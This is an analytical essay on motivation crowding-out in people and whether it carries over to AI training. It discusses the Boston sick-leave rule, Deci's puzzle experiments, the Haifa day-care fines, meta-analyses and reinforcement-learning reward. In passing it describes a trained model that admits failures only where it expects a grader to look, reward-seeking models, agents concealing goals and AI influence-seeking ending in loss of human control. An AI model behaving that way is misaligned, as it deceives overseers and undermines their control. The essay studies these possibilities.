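# Differences between human intrinsic motivation and the learned dispositions of AI systems

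## The human effect and the question of whether it carries over to AI

Paying people for something they already do willingly, or punishing them for not doing it, can weaken their own reasons for doing it. In December 2001 the Boston Fire Department replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a fifteen-day limit and docked the pay of anyone who exceeded it. The next year its firefighters claimed 13,431 sick days, up from 6,432. *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2012) presents the case as an anecdote. The fire commissioner had also cancelled the firefighters' holiday bonuses, so anger may explain much of the rise.

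Intrinsic motivation means doing something for its own sake, because it is interesting or seems right. Extrinsic motivation means doing something for a separate result, such as pay, praise or avoiding a penalty. The two often mix. As Atiq (2014) points out in *Why Motives Matter*, a driver may keep to the speed limit out of respect for the law, fear of a ticket, or both. An intrinsic motive doesn't have to be good. Frey and Jegen (2000), in *Motivation Crowding Theory*, count greed, envy and vengeance as intrinsic motives. They also retell a fable about a tailor who gets rid of a gang that jeers outside his shop by paying them to jeer, a little less each day, until they refuse to do it for a penny.

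Crowding out is the weakening of intrinsic motivation by an incentive, so that total motivation rises less than expected or falls. Frey and Jegen put this into a small model. A worker gets a benefit B from performing and bears a cost C, and both depend on the level of performance P and on the strength of the employer's intervention E, which may be a reward or a command. The worker chooses the performance P* at which one more unit of effort brings as much benefit as it costs. A stronger intervention then changes performance by

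dP*/dE = (B_PE − C_PE) / (C_PP − B_PP)

The denominator is positive, because extra effort brings diminishing benefits and rising costs, so the sign depends on the numerator. C_PE is the ordinary price effect. A reward or penalty lowers the cost of performing relative to shirking, so C_PE is negative and pushes performance up. B_PE is the change in the worker's benefit from performing well. Standard economics sets it to zero, whereas crowding out makes it negative. If it is small next to the price effect, performance still rises. An incentive can therefore raise performance while weakening the worker's intrinsic motivation, and the employer cannot tell from output during the period of payment whether that motivation has survived.

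The effect is common but not universal. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes surveyed fifty experiments and found crowding out more often than its opposite, crowding in, where an incentive strengthens people's other motives. Many incentives also have the effect that economics textbooks predict, as piece rates did for American windshield installers. Sometimes the size of the incentive matters, and sometimes its presence alone changes how people act.

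### How a language model gets its dispositions

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, the network processes an enormous amount of text, mostly written by people, and at each point computes the probability of every possible next word fragment. The training program then shifts the weights slightly to make the fragment that actually came next more probable. After enough repetitions, the network can plausibly continue a contract, a quarrel or a letter of resignation. Its training text includes a great deal about wages, bribes and favours, and about people who lost their love of a hobby once it became a job.

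Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, such as good answers to users' questions. Reinforcement learning gives the network no example to copy. The network produces its own answers, and a scoring procedure gives each a number. The number may come from human raters, from a second network that predicts what raters would prefer, or from an automatic check, such as running code against tests. Developers increasingly look to these methods, known as post-training because they follow the initial training, for gains in capability, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of an international scientific review.

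Policy gradient methods are the usual way to turn those scores into changes in the network's weights. Suppose a developer sets a programming task and the network writes eight solutions, of which three pass the tests. The algorithm compares each solution's score with a baseline, often the group's average. It calculates which direction to move each weight to make that solution more probable, then moves the weights slightly in that direction if the solution scored above the baseline, or in the opposite direction if it scored below. It then repeats the process with new tasks. The procedure does not require the network to receive its score as input.

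Training of this kind leaves the network with learned dispositions, which are stable tendencies to act in certain ways in certain situations. A model might nearly always admit it when its code fails a test. This resembles intrinsic motivation in one respect, since the model does it without the prospect of payment. But the term "learned disposition" covers only what the network does and when, whereas intrinsic motivation includes the person's reason for acting. If the developer then adds a reward in training for admitting failures, the tendency might grow stronger, stay the same, or be replaced by a tendency to admit failures only where the model expects a grader to look. A model that chooses its actions because it expects them to bring high reward is a reward-seeker.

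### Three things called "reward"

Much of the confusion in comparing people with trained networks comes from the word "reward", which has at least three meanings here.

An offered incentive is a reward or penalty that the agent can take into account before acting. The Boston sick-leave rule was an offered incentive because the firefighters could read it and plan around it. A user who promises a language model a tip for a good answer makes the same kind of offer, regardless of how the model responds to it.

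Training reward is the number that a reinforcement learning algorithm uses to update a network's weights. It arrives after the action and need not be part of the network's input. Offered incentives and training reward can occur together. For example, if the task description includes a note that hidden tests will grade the code, the network's input contains text about a reward while it works, and the algorithm applies a reward afterwards.

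The brain has its own reinforcement signal. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay on reinforcement learning and the goals of AI systems, gives the example of someone eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers the signal, which makes the thoughts and decisions that led to the bite more likely in similar situations. An employer cannot deliver this signal directly. It is also unclear how the signal relates to what people enjoy, and Turner admits to not knowing how pleasure relates to reward prediction error, the difference between the reward the brain expected and the reward it got.

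Pay is an offered incentive. It is harder to decide whether training reward resembles pay or has more in common with the brain's own reward signal. Pay and training reward both come from outside, from somebody who wants more of a certain behaviour. But pay changes a worker's habits only through the worker, who sees it, thinks about it and may resent it, and any lasting change depends on what the payment does to the brain's signal. On this description, the human counterpart of training reward is the brain's signal, and wages have no counterpart in the training procedure unless a developer writes one into the prompt. Someone who cares only about the outward pattern will instead group training reward with pay, because in both cases an outsider attaches consequences to behaviour and the behaviour shifts. Which comparison is better depends on what payment does in a brain and what training reward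 does in a network, and both are empirical questions.

### The argument under test

Researchers have proposed three main causes of crowding out in people. The first is a loss of autonomy, in which people who feel controlled by a reward or penalty stop experiencing the activity as their own choice. The second is self-perception. People partly infer their motives from their own behavior, and when a payment is visible they give less weight to their interest as a cause, which psychologists call discounting. The third is social meaning, because people read an incentive as information about the task, the person offering the incentive, or those who accept it.

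These causes suggest a reason to think that AI training is immune to crowding out. The effect depends on a need for autonomy, on inferences about one's own motives, or on how one interprets an incentive. Trained networks have none of these, so rewarding a network for something it already tends to do will not crowd the tendency out.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. But the premise about people is false if crowding out can happen without any of the three features, and there is some reason to suspect it can. Besides autonomy and the information that incentives carry, Bowles and Polanía-Reyes list a mechanism the argument omits: incentives can affect how people learn new preferences. If what a learner comes to want depends on which actions it repeats and what follows them, a learner with no self-image might show the effect too. Crowding out in animals, or in children too young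 to reason about their own motives, would support this but not settle it, since a two-year-old may dislike control long before being able to say so. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes discuss an experiment on children under two in connection with autonomy.

The premise about networks is false if they have working equivalents of the human features. A network has such an equivalent if information about an incentive changes its behaviour as it would change a person's, whether or not the network feels anything. Pretraining makes this plausible, because a network that predicts human writing well has to capture some of the patterns in how people respond to being paid, watched or distrusted.

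A working equivalent might still affect how a model responds to a prompt without affecting how training changes it. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes distinguish two ways an incentive can change people's motives. It may signal what kind of situation they are in, and so bring out one of the motives they already have. Or it may change which motives they have, so that they carry different preferences into later situations. A language model could respond to an offer in its prompt in the first way and still come through reinforcement learning with its dispositions intact. Evidence of human-like reactions to promised tips therefore doesn't establish how training affects a model. If either premise turns out to be false, that removes a reason for confidence, but it doesn't show that crowding out occurs in networks.

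Turner argues from how training reward works and makes no claim about which human features networks lack. Training reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, and Turner thinks a network trained this way will not, in general, pursue reward as its goal. If that is right, the network has not received anything like a payment that it could resent, interpret or discount. Turner had not analysed what changes when the network is a pretrained language model, which is the case at issue here.

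One of the two arguments can hold when the other fails. Even a network that was as sensitive about money as people are might be unaffected by a numerical reward it never perceives. A network might also become a reward-seeker without having any sense of autonomy.

### Why the answer matters

Economists have written extensively about how one party (the principal) can get another (the agent) to act in the principal's interest when the two want different things and the principal cannot see everything the agent does. Employers and workers are the standard case. Several writers have used this literature to reason about AI. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, cites it against a prediction by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that influence-seeking AI systems could end in humans losing control. Hanson's definition of an agent, "someone you pay to assist you," comes from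 paid work. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, draw on the economics of contracts that cannot cover every circumstance. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies the principal-agent framework to language-model agents that conceal goals of their own.

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, are more cautious. After an extensive search that included asking specialists in contract theory, they found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent, the situation that matters most with highly capable AI. They also warn that results in this field depend heavily on each model's details, and that most models assume somebody can enforce the contract. One reader responded to the point about enforcement by arguing that the "contract" with an AI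 system is a metaphor for people directly setting what the system is motivated to do. If so, the comparison with employment is weaker, because no employer can directly set a worker's motives.

Whether the record of incentives in firms is evidence about training capable AI depends on why crowding out does or does not carry over. If it does not occur in networks because they lack the human features behind it, they are closer than people are to the agent of standard economics, for whom B_PE is zero, and the successes of incentive pay become more relevant to them. If it does not occur because training reward is not a payment, neither the successes nor the failures in that record are much evidence about training, and the record could bear only on incentives that a model is told about. But if crowding out does occur in networks, a developer who rewards honesty that a model already shows may be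 repeating the Boston Fire Department's mistake.

The evidence for crowding out is disputed. Frey and Jegen quote the economist Canice Prendergast, who wrote in 1999 that there was little conclusive evidence of it, particularly in workplaces. They reply that competition would hide the effect, since successful firms find ways to use incentives that their staff experience as supportive rather than controlling. If they are right, the workplaces economists can study are disproportionately those that avoided the problem, and the lack of visible crowding out there gives little reassurance to developers designing rewards for a new kind of agent.

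## Laboratory experiments on people: autonomy and self-perception

Deci (1971), in *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation*, tested whether paying people for something they enjoy leaves them less interested in it than before. Behaviourism, the dominant school of psychology around 1970, explained behaviour by its external consequences. On this view, a reward makes an action more frequent, and when the rewards stop, the action gradually returns to its earlier level. Payment for an enjoyable activity should therefore add to the enjoyment while the payment lasts and have no effect afterwards.

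### Puzzles, headlines and drawings

In Deci's first experiment, students came to a laboratory on three different days to assemble shapes from the pieces of a three-dimensional puzzle. Partway through the first and last sessions, the experimenter made an excuse and left the room for eight minutes. The students could go on with the puzzles, read magazines or do something else, while a hidden observer timed how long they spent on the puzzles. The free-choice measure is how long a person keeps at an activity once the reward has ended and nobody requires it. The students were not paid for this time, saw nobody watching and had other things to do, so those who kept solving puzzles presumably did so out of interest.

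In the second session, Deci offered one group a dollar for each puzzle they solved and said nothing about money to the other. In the third, he told the paid students that the budget had covered only one paid session. In the free period that followed, they spent much less time on the puzzles than they had at the start, and their time also fell relative to that of the unpaid students. In *Beyond Reinforcement*, a retrospective on these experiments, Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico (2019) point out that with only 24 students the difference was marginally significant, so it could have been due to chance. They also doubt that the free periods were entirely free, since a student in the middle of an experiment may still feel some pressure to perform.

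Deci then ran an experiment at a college newspaper, where two teams of four students wrote headlines on separate schedules. After four ordinary weeks, he paid one team fifty cents a headline for three weeks, then told its members that the money had run out. He secretly timed both teams throughout. The unpaid team kept getting faster, while the formerly paid team hardly improved and tended to miss more work. Deci took speed as a sign of interest, but someone who enjoys writing headlines might spend longer on them. With only one team in each condition, any other difference between the teams could have produced the result.

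A third experiment repeated the first with praise in place of money. In the praise group, students who solved a puzzle heard that they had done very well and that many others had failed, while those who didn't solve it heard that it was hard and that they had been making good progress. Interest declined over the sessions among students who received no praise and held steady among those who did. Deci had 24 students in each laboratory experiment and eight people at the newspaper. Richard Ryan, who worked with Deci to build the theory of motivation that grew out of these experiments, concedes with his colleagues that a leading journal would very likely reject such a paper today.

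Lepper, Greene and Nisbett (1973), in *Undermining Children's Intrinsic Interest with Extrinsic Reward*, used a better design and found the effect in nursery school children. They chose 51 children, aged three to five, who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens during free play. An experimenter then asked each child to draw some pictures. Eighteen children had first agreed to draw for a "Good Player" certificate. Another eighteen got the same certificate as a surprise afterwards, and fifteen neither expected nor received one. One to two weeks later, the teachers put the pens out again among the other toys, and observers recorded what the children chose to do.

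The children who had drawn for the certificate now spent about 9 per cent of their time drawing, compared with 17 per cent for those who never got a certificate and 18 per cent for those who got one as a surprise. So knowing about the certificate before they drew, rather than receiving it, lowered the children's interest, or at least their drawing.

### Two explanations and what each one requires

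Deci took his explanation from the psychologist Richard de Charms, who had written in 1968 about the difference between feeling like the origin of one's actions and feeling like a pawn. Deci's own version, cognitive evaluation theory, reached its mature form in a 1980 review he wrote with Ryan. The theory assumes that people need to experience their actions as their own and to feel competent, and that an interesting activity is satisfying partly because it meets those two needs. It distinguishes a reward's controlling aspect, the pressure to act in order to get it, from its informational aspect, the feedback it gives people on how well they are doing.

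If the controlling aspect dominates, the person comes to see the reward as the cause of the activity and loses the sense of acting on their own initiative. The activity is then less satisfying, so when the reward stops, the person does less of it than before. If the informational aspect dominates, the person feels more competent, and their interest holds or grows. In *The Support of Autonomy and the Control of Behavior*, Deci and Ryan (1987) extended the distinction beyond rewards, arguing that deadlines, classrooms and even the demands people make on themselves can either promote choice or press people towards a particular outcome.

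This explanation applies only to an agent that meets four conditions. The agent must register whether something outside it is steering its behaviour. It must also have a standing need to be the source of its own actions, which outside control frustrates. A thermostat responds when someone turns the dial, but it has no such need. The activity's appeal must depend partly on meeting the agent's need. Finally, the loss of appeal must outlast the reward, because the free-choice measure records what the agent does after the reward has gone.

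Lepper and his colleagues started from a different idea, the self-perception theory of the social psychologist Daryl Bem. Bem proposed that people often cannot observe their own attitudes directly and instead infer them much as an onlooker would, from their behavior and its circumstances. On this account, a child who sees the pens again judges how much she likes drawing by considering why she drew before. She would conclude that she liked it if she had drawn without a reward, but if she drew to win a certificate, the certificate explains her behavior and she discounts her own interest as a cause. She then acts on the lower estimate and picks another toy.

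The self-perception explanation does not depend on an unmet need. The child could feel entirely free, be delighted with her certificate, and still conclude that drawing is something one does for prizes. But the explanation does require several steps, whether or not they are conscious. The agent must keep some record of what it did and why it might have done it, including the reward. It must treat the reward as a possible cause of the action, which makes sense only if it knew of the reward in advance. It must then give less weight to its own interest as a cause, because the reward could also explain the action. Its view of its interests must be unsettled enough for this evidence to change it, and the revised view must last until the next occasion and guide behaviour then.

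In both Deci's and Bem's accounts, the person first comes to see the reward as the cause of the activity. For Deci this change matters because it removes a satisfaction, and for Bem because it alters a belief. An experiment that only changes what people see as the cause of their behaviour therefore cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

### Effect sizes and the quarrel over them

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) combined 128 studies. *When do extrinsic rewards undermine intrinsic motivation?* (Lehtivuori, 2023), a doctoral thesis at the University of Turku, pooled 142 randomised laboratory experiments. Both express results as d, the difference between the rewarded and unrewarded groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation. A d of −0.40 on the free-choice measure means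 that the average rewarded person spent less time on the activity than roughly two thirds of the unrewarded people.

| Type of reward (free-choice measure) | Deci and colleagues (1999) | Lehtivuori |
|---|---|---|
| All rewards | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| All tangible rewards | −0.34 | −0.39 |
| All expected rewards | −0.36 | −0.41 |
| For taking part in the task | −0.40 | −0.42 |
| For completing the task | −0.36 | −0.48 |
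| For doing well at the task | −0.28 | −0.24 |
| Unexpected | 0.01 (not significant) | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Not tied to the task | −0.14 (not significant) | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Positive feedback | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The two sets of figures agree closely, but they are not independent, because Lehtivuori followed the categories of the 1999 analysis and must have included many of the same experiments. The thesis also drew only on peer-reviewed articles, and journals are less likely to publish a small study that found no effect, so the true effects may be somewhat smaller.

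Deci and his colleagues were answering Cameron and Pierce (1994), who had pooled 96 experiments and concluded that rewards do not generally reduce intrinsic motivation. They found one exception, a small drop in free-choice time when people expected a tangible reward just for doing a task. Two years later, Cameron and Robert Eisenberger called the harmful effect of rewards a myth. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, replied that the 1994 analysis was seriously flawed and its conclusions incorrect. According to Ryan and colleagues, the reanalysis revealed incorrect numbers and misclassified studies. The two sides also disagreed about dull tasks. Cameron and Pierce had averaged the results for dull and interesting tasks, but rewards cannot reduce people's interest in a task that never interested them.

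Cameron, Banko and Pierce responded in 2001 with a meta-analysis that separated dull tasks from interesting ones. Rewards increased the time people later spent on dull tasks. On interesting tasks, the analysis found harm when the reward was tangible, promised beforehand and only loosely tied to how well people did. Lehtivuori lists this analysis among the reviews that contradict Deci's. Ryan and colleagues count only one dissenting meta-analysis in the field, which is hard to reconcile with Lehtivuori's description of a debate without consensus. But Cameron's group and Deci's both found that people who are promised a prize simply for doing an interesting task do less of it afterwards. They disagree about how far the harm extends and how much teachers and employers should worry about it.

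### Attempts to tell autonomy from self-perception

The difference between expected and unexpected rewards is the most stable pattern in the table, and both theories predict it. An unexpected reward cannot have controlled the child while she was drawing, and it cannot explain why she drew. Paying people just to attend does not reduce their interest, for much the same reason. Deci found in 1972 that students he paid for attending the experiment, whatever they did there, kept their interest in the puzzles.

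Training reward resembles the surprise certificate in that it arrives after the action and the network need not know of it. On that basis, the human results would suggest no crowding out. But reinforcement learning rewards a network repeatedly, and Lepper's children were surprised only once. A child who received a certificate after every drawing would soon draw expecting one, and the experiments on unexpected rewards did not test that case.

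Praise gives Deci's cognitive evaluation theory more support. In both meta-analyses, people who received praise later spent more time on the activity than people who received none. The theory predicts this increase from the need to feel competent. Discounting can explain why praise does no harm, since praise is usually unexpected, but it doesn't readily explain the increase. However, in one of Deci's 1972 experiments, praise raised men's intrinsic motivation but not women's, which nobody had predicted. A behaviourist could also argue that the increase occurs simply because praise is a good reinforcer, and not because people need to feel competent.

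The theories also make different predictions about rewards for doing well. A prize for high performance explains a person's effort at least as fully as a prize for taking part, so simple discounting gives no reason to expect it to do less damage. On Deci's theory, it is just as controlling, but it is also evidence that the winner is good at the task, which offsets some of the harm. Both meta-analyses found the smaller effect that Deci's theory implies. This is only a modest success, because the theory doesn't specify how strong the controlling and informational aspects are and so could have fit almost any ordering of the three kinds of reward. Lehtivuori's largest effect, for instance, was for rewards for completing a task, even though these also provide some evidence of competence.

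Experiments that vary the wording of a reward allow a sharper comparison, because the reward itself can stay the same. Ryan, Mims and Koestner reported in 1983 that praise increased intrinsic motivation when they phrased it as information but not when they phrased it to control. Someone who favours self-perception could reply that controlling words make outside pressure a more obvious cause of the behaviour, so people discount their own interest more.

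The same pattern appears faintly in workplaces. Lehtivuori pooled 42 samples of employees and found almost no overall correlation between performance pay and intrinsic motivation at work (0.05), though results varied enormously between studies. The correlation was −0.10 where employees experienced the pay as more controlling than informative. These studies were observational, and people who already dislike their jobs may be more likely to call their bonuses controlling.

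Researchers can also vary choice without offering rewards. *On the Importance of Self-Determination for Intrinsically-Motivated Behavior* describes an experiment in which pairs of people solved puzzles. One member of each pair chose which puzzles to do and how long to spend on each, and the other received the same puzzles with the same time limits. The choosers were more intrinsically motivated afterwards. Nobody was paid, so the difference cannot come from people attributing their effort to payment, which favours the autonomy explanation. But the puzzles were also selected to suit the chooser's taste rather than the partner's, which could explain the difference too.

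A 2013 experiment by Dominguez and colleagues partly addresses this objection. They offered four- to six-year-olds vegetables that the children had rated about equally, and those who could pick their vegetable ate more. This is evidence about choice, but the experiment measured how much the children ate at the table, not whether they kept up an activity afterwards. Self-perception could also explain the result, since people who see themselves choose something have grounds for thinking that they like it.

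Self-reports of interest do not fit the self-perception account well. If rewards reduce motivation by lowering people's estimate of how much they like an activity, the drop should show up when researchers ask them. In the 1999 analysis, rewards for taking part and for completing a task reduced self-reported interest by only 0.15 and 0.17, less than half the drop in free-choice behaviour. Lehtivuori found a drop in self-reported interest of 0.16 when people were rewarded for taking part, and a small rise of 0.11 when the reward depended on doing well.

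Questionnaires are imprecise, and someone who has just been paid may confuse enjoying the money with enjoying the puzzle. But this mismatch is a bigger problem for a theory based on people's beliefs about themselves than for one based on satisfaction. It is still a problem for Deci's theory, since people should notice when an activity has stopped being satisfying.

Age differences pose another problem for the self-perception explanation. Deci and colleagues found in 1999 that tangible rewards tended to reduce intrinsic motivation more in children than in college students. If the effect depended on careful reasoning about the causes of one's own behaviour, it should be larger in students, who are better at such reasoning. However, children may have less settled views of what they like, so a single certificate may change those views more easily.

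### Explanations that use neither feature

Some critics doubted the methods. Calder (1975), in *The Interaction of intrinsic and extrinsic motivation*, described several problems with Deci's experiments and questioned the other evidence for de Charms's hypothesis. The small samples matter less now that other researchers have found the effect with different tasks, rewards and age groups. But behaviourists also offered explanations of the effect itself, which bear directly on whether crowding out requires autonomy or self-perception.

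One possible explanation for people solving fewer puzzles after payment ends is boredom. People who are paid per puzzle may solve more during the paid period and be tired of them by the time it ends. Another is that people learn when an activity pays. When no payment is offered after a paid session, they infer that puzzles currently earn nothing and turn to something else. A third is disappointment. Someone who expects a reward and doesn't get it may make less effort than someone who never expected one.

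Each of these requires only that an agent tire of repetition, tell paid situations from unpaid ones, or react when a reward it has learned to expect is missing. The agent doesn't have to want to choose its own actions or hold any view of why it acts.

Economists have examined the last possibility. Madrian writes in *If You Pay a Mouse To Eat a Cookie* that traditional economic models imply that paying people for an enjoyable activity leads them to do more of it. Esteves-Sorenson and Broce (2022), in *Do Monetary Incentives Undermine Performance on Intrinsically Enjoyable Tasks?*, reviewed more than a hundred earlier tests and complained that typical experiments do not report a full set of performance measures. A study that reports only the time people spent may omit contrary evidence about how much they did or how well they did it.

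Esteves-Sorenson and Broce also ran a field experiment with students willing to taste and rate cookies without pay. It built on the usual two-session design, in which people are paid in the first session and unexpectedly not paid in the second. Pay raised performance. Performance suffered when people expected to be paid and then were not. Esteves-Sorenson and Broce attribute this to the withdrawal of the money rather than to a loss of interest in the task.

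This is a serious problem for Deci's first two experiments. He told the puzzle-solvers that the budget was too small and the headline writers that the funds had run out, so both groups had reason to feel let down. Disappointment would also explain some of the contrasts that seemed to favour cognitive evaluation theory, because neither praise nor pay for attendance in a single session involves a broken promise.

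Disappointment explains the nursery school results less well. Every child who expected a certificate got one, and nobody had promised another when the pens reappeared a week or two later. Many later experiments, including Deci's own from 1972, also gave people their reward and measured free choice in the same session, without announcing that future pay had been cancelled. A child might still have hoped for a second certificate, but disappointment would have to be quite persistent to explain all of these results. Higher output during the paid session does not count against crowding out, because Frey and Jegen's model allows performance to rise while interest falls. The second session is the better test, though it remains to be settled whether broken expectations explain all of the drop there or only part of it.

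### How much the experiments say about autonomy and self-perception

The experiments are good evidence that promising people a tangible reward for an interesting activity reduces how much they do it afterwards, but weaker evidence of why. Cognitive evaluation theory explains the findings on praise, rewards for doing well and people's reports of their own interest better than self-perception theory does, though mostly because it includes a need for competence as well as autonomy. The need for competence explains why some rewards increase motivation, but this doesn't establish that other rewards reduce it by frustrating the need for autonomy.

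Ryan and colleagues go further and describe people's feelings of self-determination as a mediator, meaning that reward weakens those feelings and this in turn reduces interest. Even if they are right, reward may also reduce interest in other ways. Someone who doesn't feel controlled, for example, may still lose interest because the paid sessions taught them to expect pay.

Experiments on ordinary students and schoolchildren cannot show that autonomy or self-perception is necessary for the effect. Experimenters can make people feel more or less controlled, and can make a reward more or less obvious as a cause, but they cannot find participants who have no wish to direct their own lives and no opinions about why they do things. Every participant in the 1999 and 2023 analyses presumably had both, or at least the beginnings of both. The argument that AI systems are immune requires the effect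 to vanish in a learner that has neither, which these experiments cannot test.

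## Fines, payments and what they communicate

Economists have studied how incentives can crowd out motivation through what people infer from them. People who face an incentive can ask why someone chose it, and what they infer is the incentive's social meaning. For example, a child whose parents offer money for trying a new food has some reason to suspect that the food is unpleasant. This cause of crowding out doesn't depend on a need for autonomy or on how people see their own motives.

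### A fine for late parents in Haifa

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a twenty-week study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and when a parent came late, a teacher had to stay with the child. The contract with parents mentioned no penalty. The researchers counted late pick-ups for four weeks, and then six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70 at the time, for each child whose parent came more than ten minutes late. The other four centres introduced no fine. A babysitter then earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, so the fine was small but not trivial. The six centres cancelled the fine without explanation at the start of the seventeenth week, and the researchers kept counting for another four weeks.

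| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

The six centres had about 34 children each, so late pick-ups rose from roughly one in twenty to one in ten. Lateness climbed over the first few weeks of the fine and then levelled off. The further rise after the fine ended was not statistically significant, but lateness clearly did not return to its old level.

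The last four weeks resemble the free-choice measure in the psychologists' experiments, since the incentive had been removed by then. But the motive is different, because few parents leave work on time for the enjoyment of it. If they had an intrinsic motive, it was consideration for the teachers or a sense that lateness is wrong.

Gneezy and Rustichini give two main explanations and say they cannot use their data to choose between them. In one, parents are rational and entirely selfish, but they don't know what the manager will do if they are often late. She might expel a child, or she might be unable to do anything worse than charge a small sum. While parents are unsure, they keep their lateness low enough that neither kind of manager would bother to act. The fine convinces them that she can't do anything worse, and since extra time is worth more than 10 shekels to them, they come late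 more often. Cancelling the fine doesn't make them unsure again, so lateness stays high. This explanation also fits the gradual rise in lateness, because cautious parents would increase it a little at a time to see how the manager responds.

The other explanation is that the fine changed which social norm parents followed. Before the fine, they may have regarded the teacher who stayed late as doing them a favour, and decent people don't take advantage of favours. The fine turned her time into something they could buy, and people feel free to buy as much as they like. This explains why lateness rose, but not why it stayed high after the fine ended and her time was free again. Gneezy and Rustichini therefore add a third norm, that whatever has once been for sale remains a commodity. They concede that using three norms to explain three facts may not look ideal.

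They support this with another of their experiments, in which people answered fifty IQ test questions for a flat payment of 60 shekels. Those who could also earn a tenth of a shekel for each right answer did worse than those who heard nothing about extra money. Mentioning even a tiny extra payment seems to have changed what people thought they owed the experimenters.

Only the explanation based on norms involves crowding out, because a selfish parent who feared expulsion had no intrinsic motive to lose. The best-known field experiment on the subject may therefore show that an incentive can backfire without showing that it weakened anyone's intrinsic motivation.

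### Doubts about the day-care study

The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein found it hard to believe that the experiment had run as described. In remarks that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes in *Revenge of the Game Theorist*, Rubinstein says that nobody had tried to check the research assistants' records and that he could not get permission to talk to the teachers. A reader commenting on the blog post *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* (2024) argues that lateness varied widely within some centres and that four weeks may be too short to establish what was normal. One of the centres with a fine had 35 late pick-ups one week and 10 the next. Still, random swings would seldom produce the overall pattern, in which lateness rose in all six centres with a fine and rose slightly in only one of the other four.

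In a preliminary draft, Gneezy and Rustichini (1998) listed a seventh centre with a fine, where late pick-ups hardly changed, from 6.25 a week before the fine to 6.3 during it and 5 afterwards. In the published paper, they cover ten centres and explain that the recordings from two others were incomplete. With the seventh centre included, the fined group's averages for the three periods become 7.8, 14.9 and 16.8, so the rise is smaller but still large.

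Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, repeated the experiment in ten centres, this time keeping records for each family. The managers also agreed to take calls from Rubinstein. Lateness again rose in the centres with a fine, and it rose further after the fine ended. The increase was larger among families who were often late to begin with. If the fine increased lateness mainly by relieving considerate parents of guilt, one might expect the biggest change among punctual parents, although they may have had less use for the extra time. The study is a short note by the same two economists, so it is not an independent replication.

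Another team described the day-care situation to people in an online survey, asked what they would do, and found very little evidence that fines had displaced social motives. Respondents said they would be late less often if they faced a fine, and their answers returned to the starting level once the fine was gone. But people answering questions about an imaginary day-care centre may not foresee how they would behave at a real one.

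A real fine did reduce lateness in Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d’une sanction*, report that late pick-ups at its 32 municipal centres fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013, after the town began fining parents. The study had no comparison group, and the parents were already very punctual. Unlike the managers in Haifa, the town consulted parents beforehand, justified the fine by the trouble that lateness caused the staff, and based the amount on the length of the delay and the family's income. It could also exclude a child in extreme cases.

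Under both explanations of the Haifa results, a fine of this kind should work better. Parents in Asnières had heard that lateness was unfair to the staff, so they had less reason to treat it as a service they could buy. They also knew that lateness could bring a worse penalty than the fine. Because the town made all these changes together, nobody can tell which mattered.

Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, came closer to isolating what a fine communicates. They paid people in advance to do a task. Anyone who failed to do it kept the money but left a partner with extra work. Some people faced no fine, some a low fine, and some a fine in proportion to the harm. The fines went to the partner. On average the fines made no difference, but people who cared about others kept the agreement less often when there was a fine, while self-interested people kept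 it more often.

In a final version of the experiment, the fine went to the experimenter instead of the partner, so nobody could regard it as compensation for the extra work. This fine made the people who cared about others more likely to keep the agreement. The reversal is good evidence for the explanation based on norms. A loss of autonomy doesn't readily explain it, because a fine puts pressure on people no matter who receives it.

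*Fee vs Fine* describes an experiment in which people could take money and faced either a fee paid beforehand or a fine of the same size paid afterwards. The fee reduced the amount they took, whereas the fine had no significant effect overall. This result fits less well with the idea that a price works as permission, which predicts that the fee would be less effective than the fine. But paying in advance may also make a cost harder to ignore, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of timing from that of the label.

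### What a bonus reveals about the task

These experiments suggest that what an incentive communicates matters, but they don't give a general rule for when an incentive will backfire. Bénabou and Tirole (2003) derive one in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*. Frey and Jegen had allowed that an employer's intervention could lower the worker's benefit from performing well, but in Bénabou and Tirole's model this loss follows from what the worker infers from the intervention.

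A principal, such as a manager or teacher, knows something that the agent does not, for instance how enjoyable a task is (β). Knowing β, the principal chooses a policy p, which might be a bonus, close supervision or praise. The agent sees p and may also have some private indication σ of β. The agent then chooses how much effort e to make, based on an estimate of β, written β̂(σ, p). The estimate depends partly on p because the agent infers what the principal knows from the policy the principal chose. Bénabou and Tirole call this inference the "looking-glass self", a phrase from the sociologist Charles Cooley.

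A slightly larger bonus then changes the principal's payoff U by the sum of three terms:

∂U/∂p + (∂U/∂e)(∂e/∂p) + (∂U/∂e)(∂e/∂β̂)(∂β̂/∂p)

The first term is the direct cost of the bonus, the second is the ordinary effect of money on effort, and the third is the bonus's effect through the agent's beliefs. If the agent takes a bonus as bad news about the task, ∂β̂/∂p is negative and the third term counteracts the second. The best choice for the principal is a bonus at which the three terms sum to zero on average.

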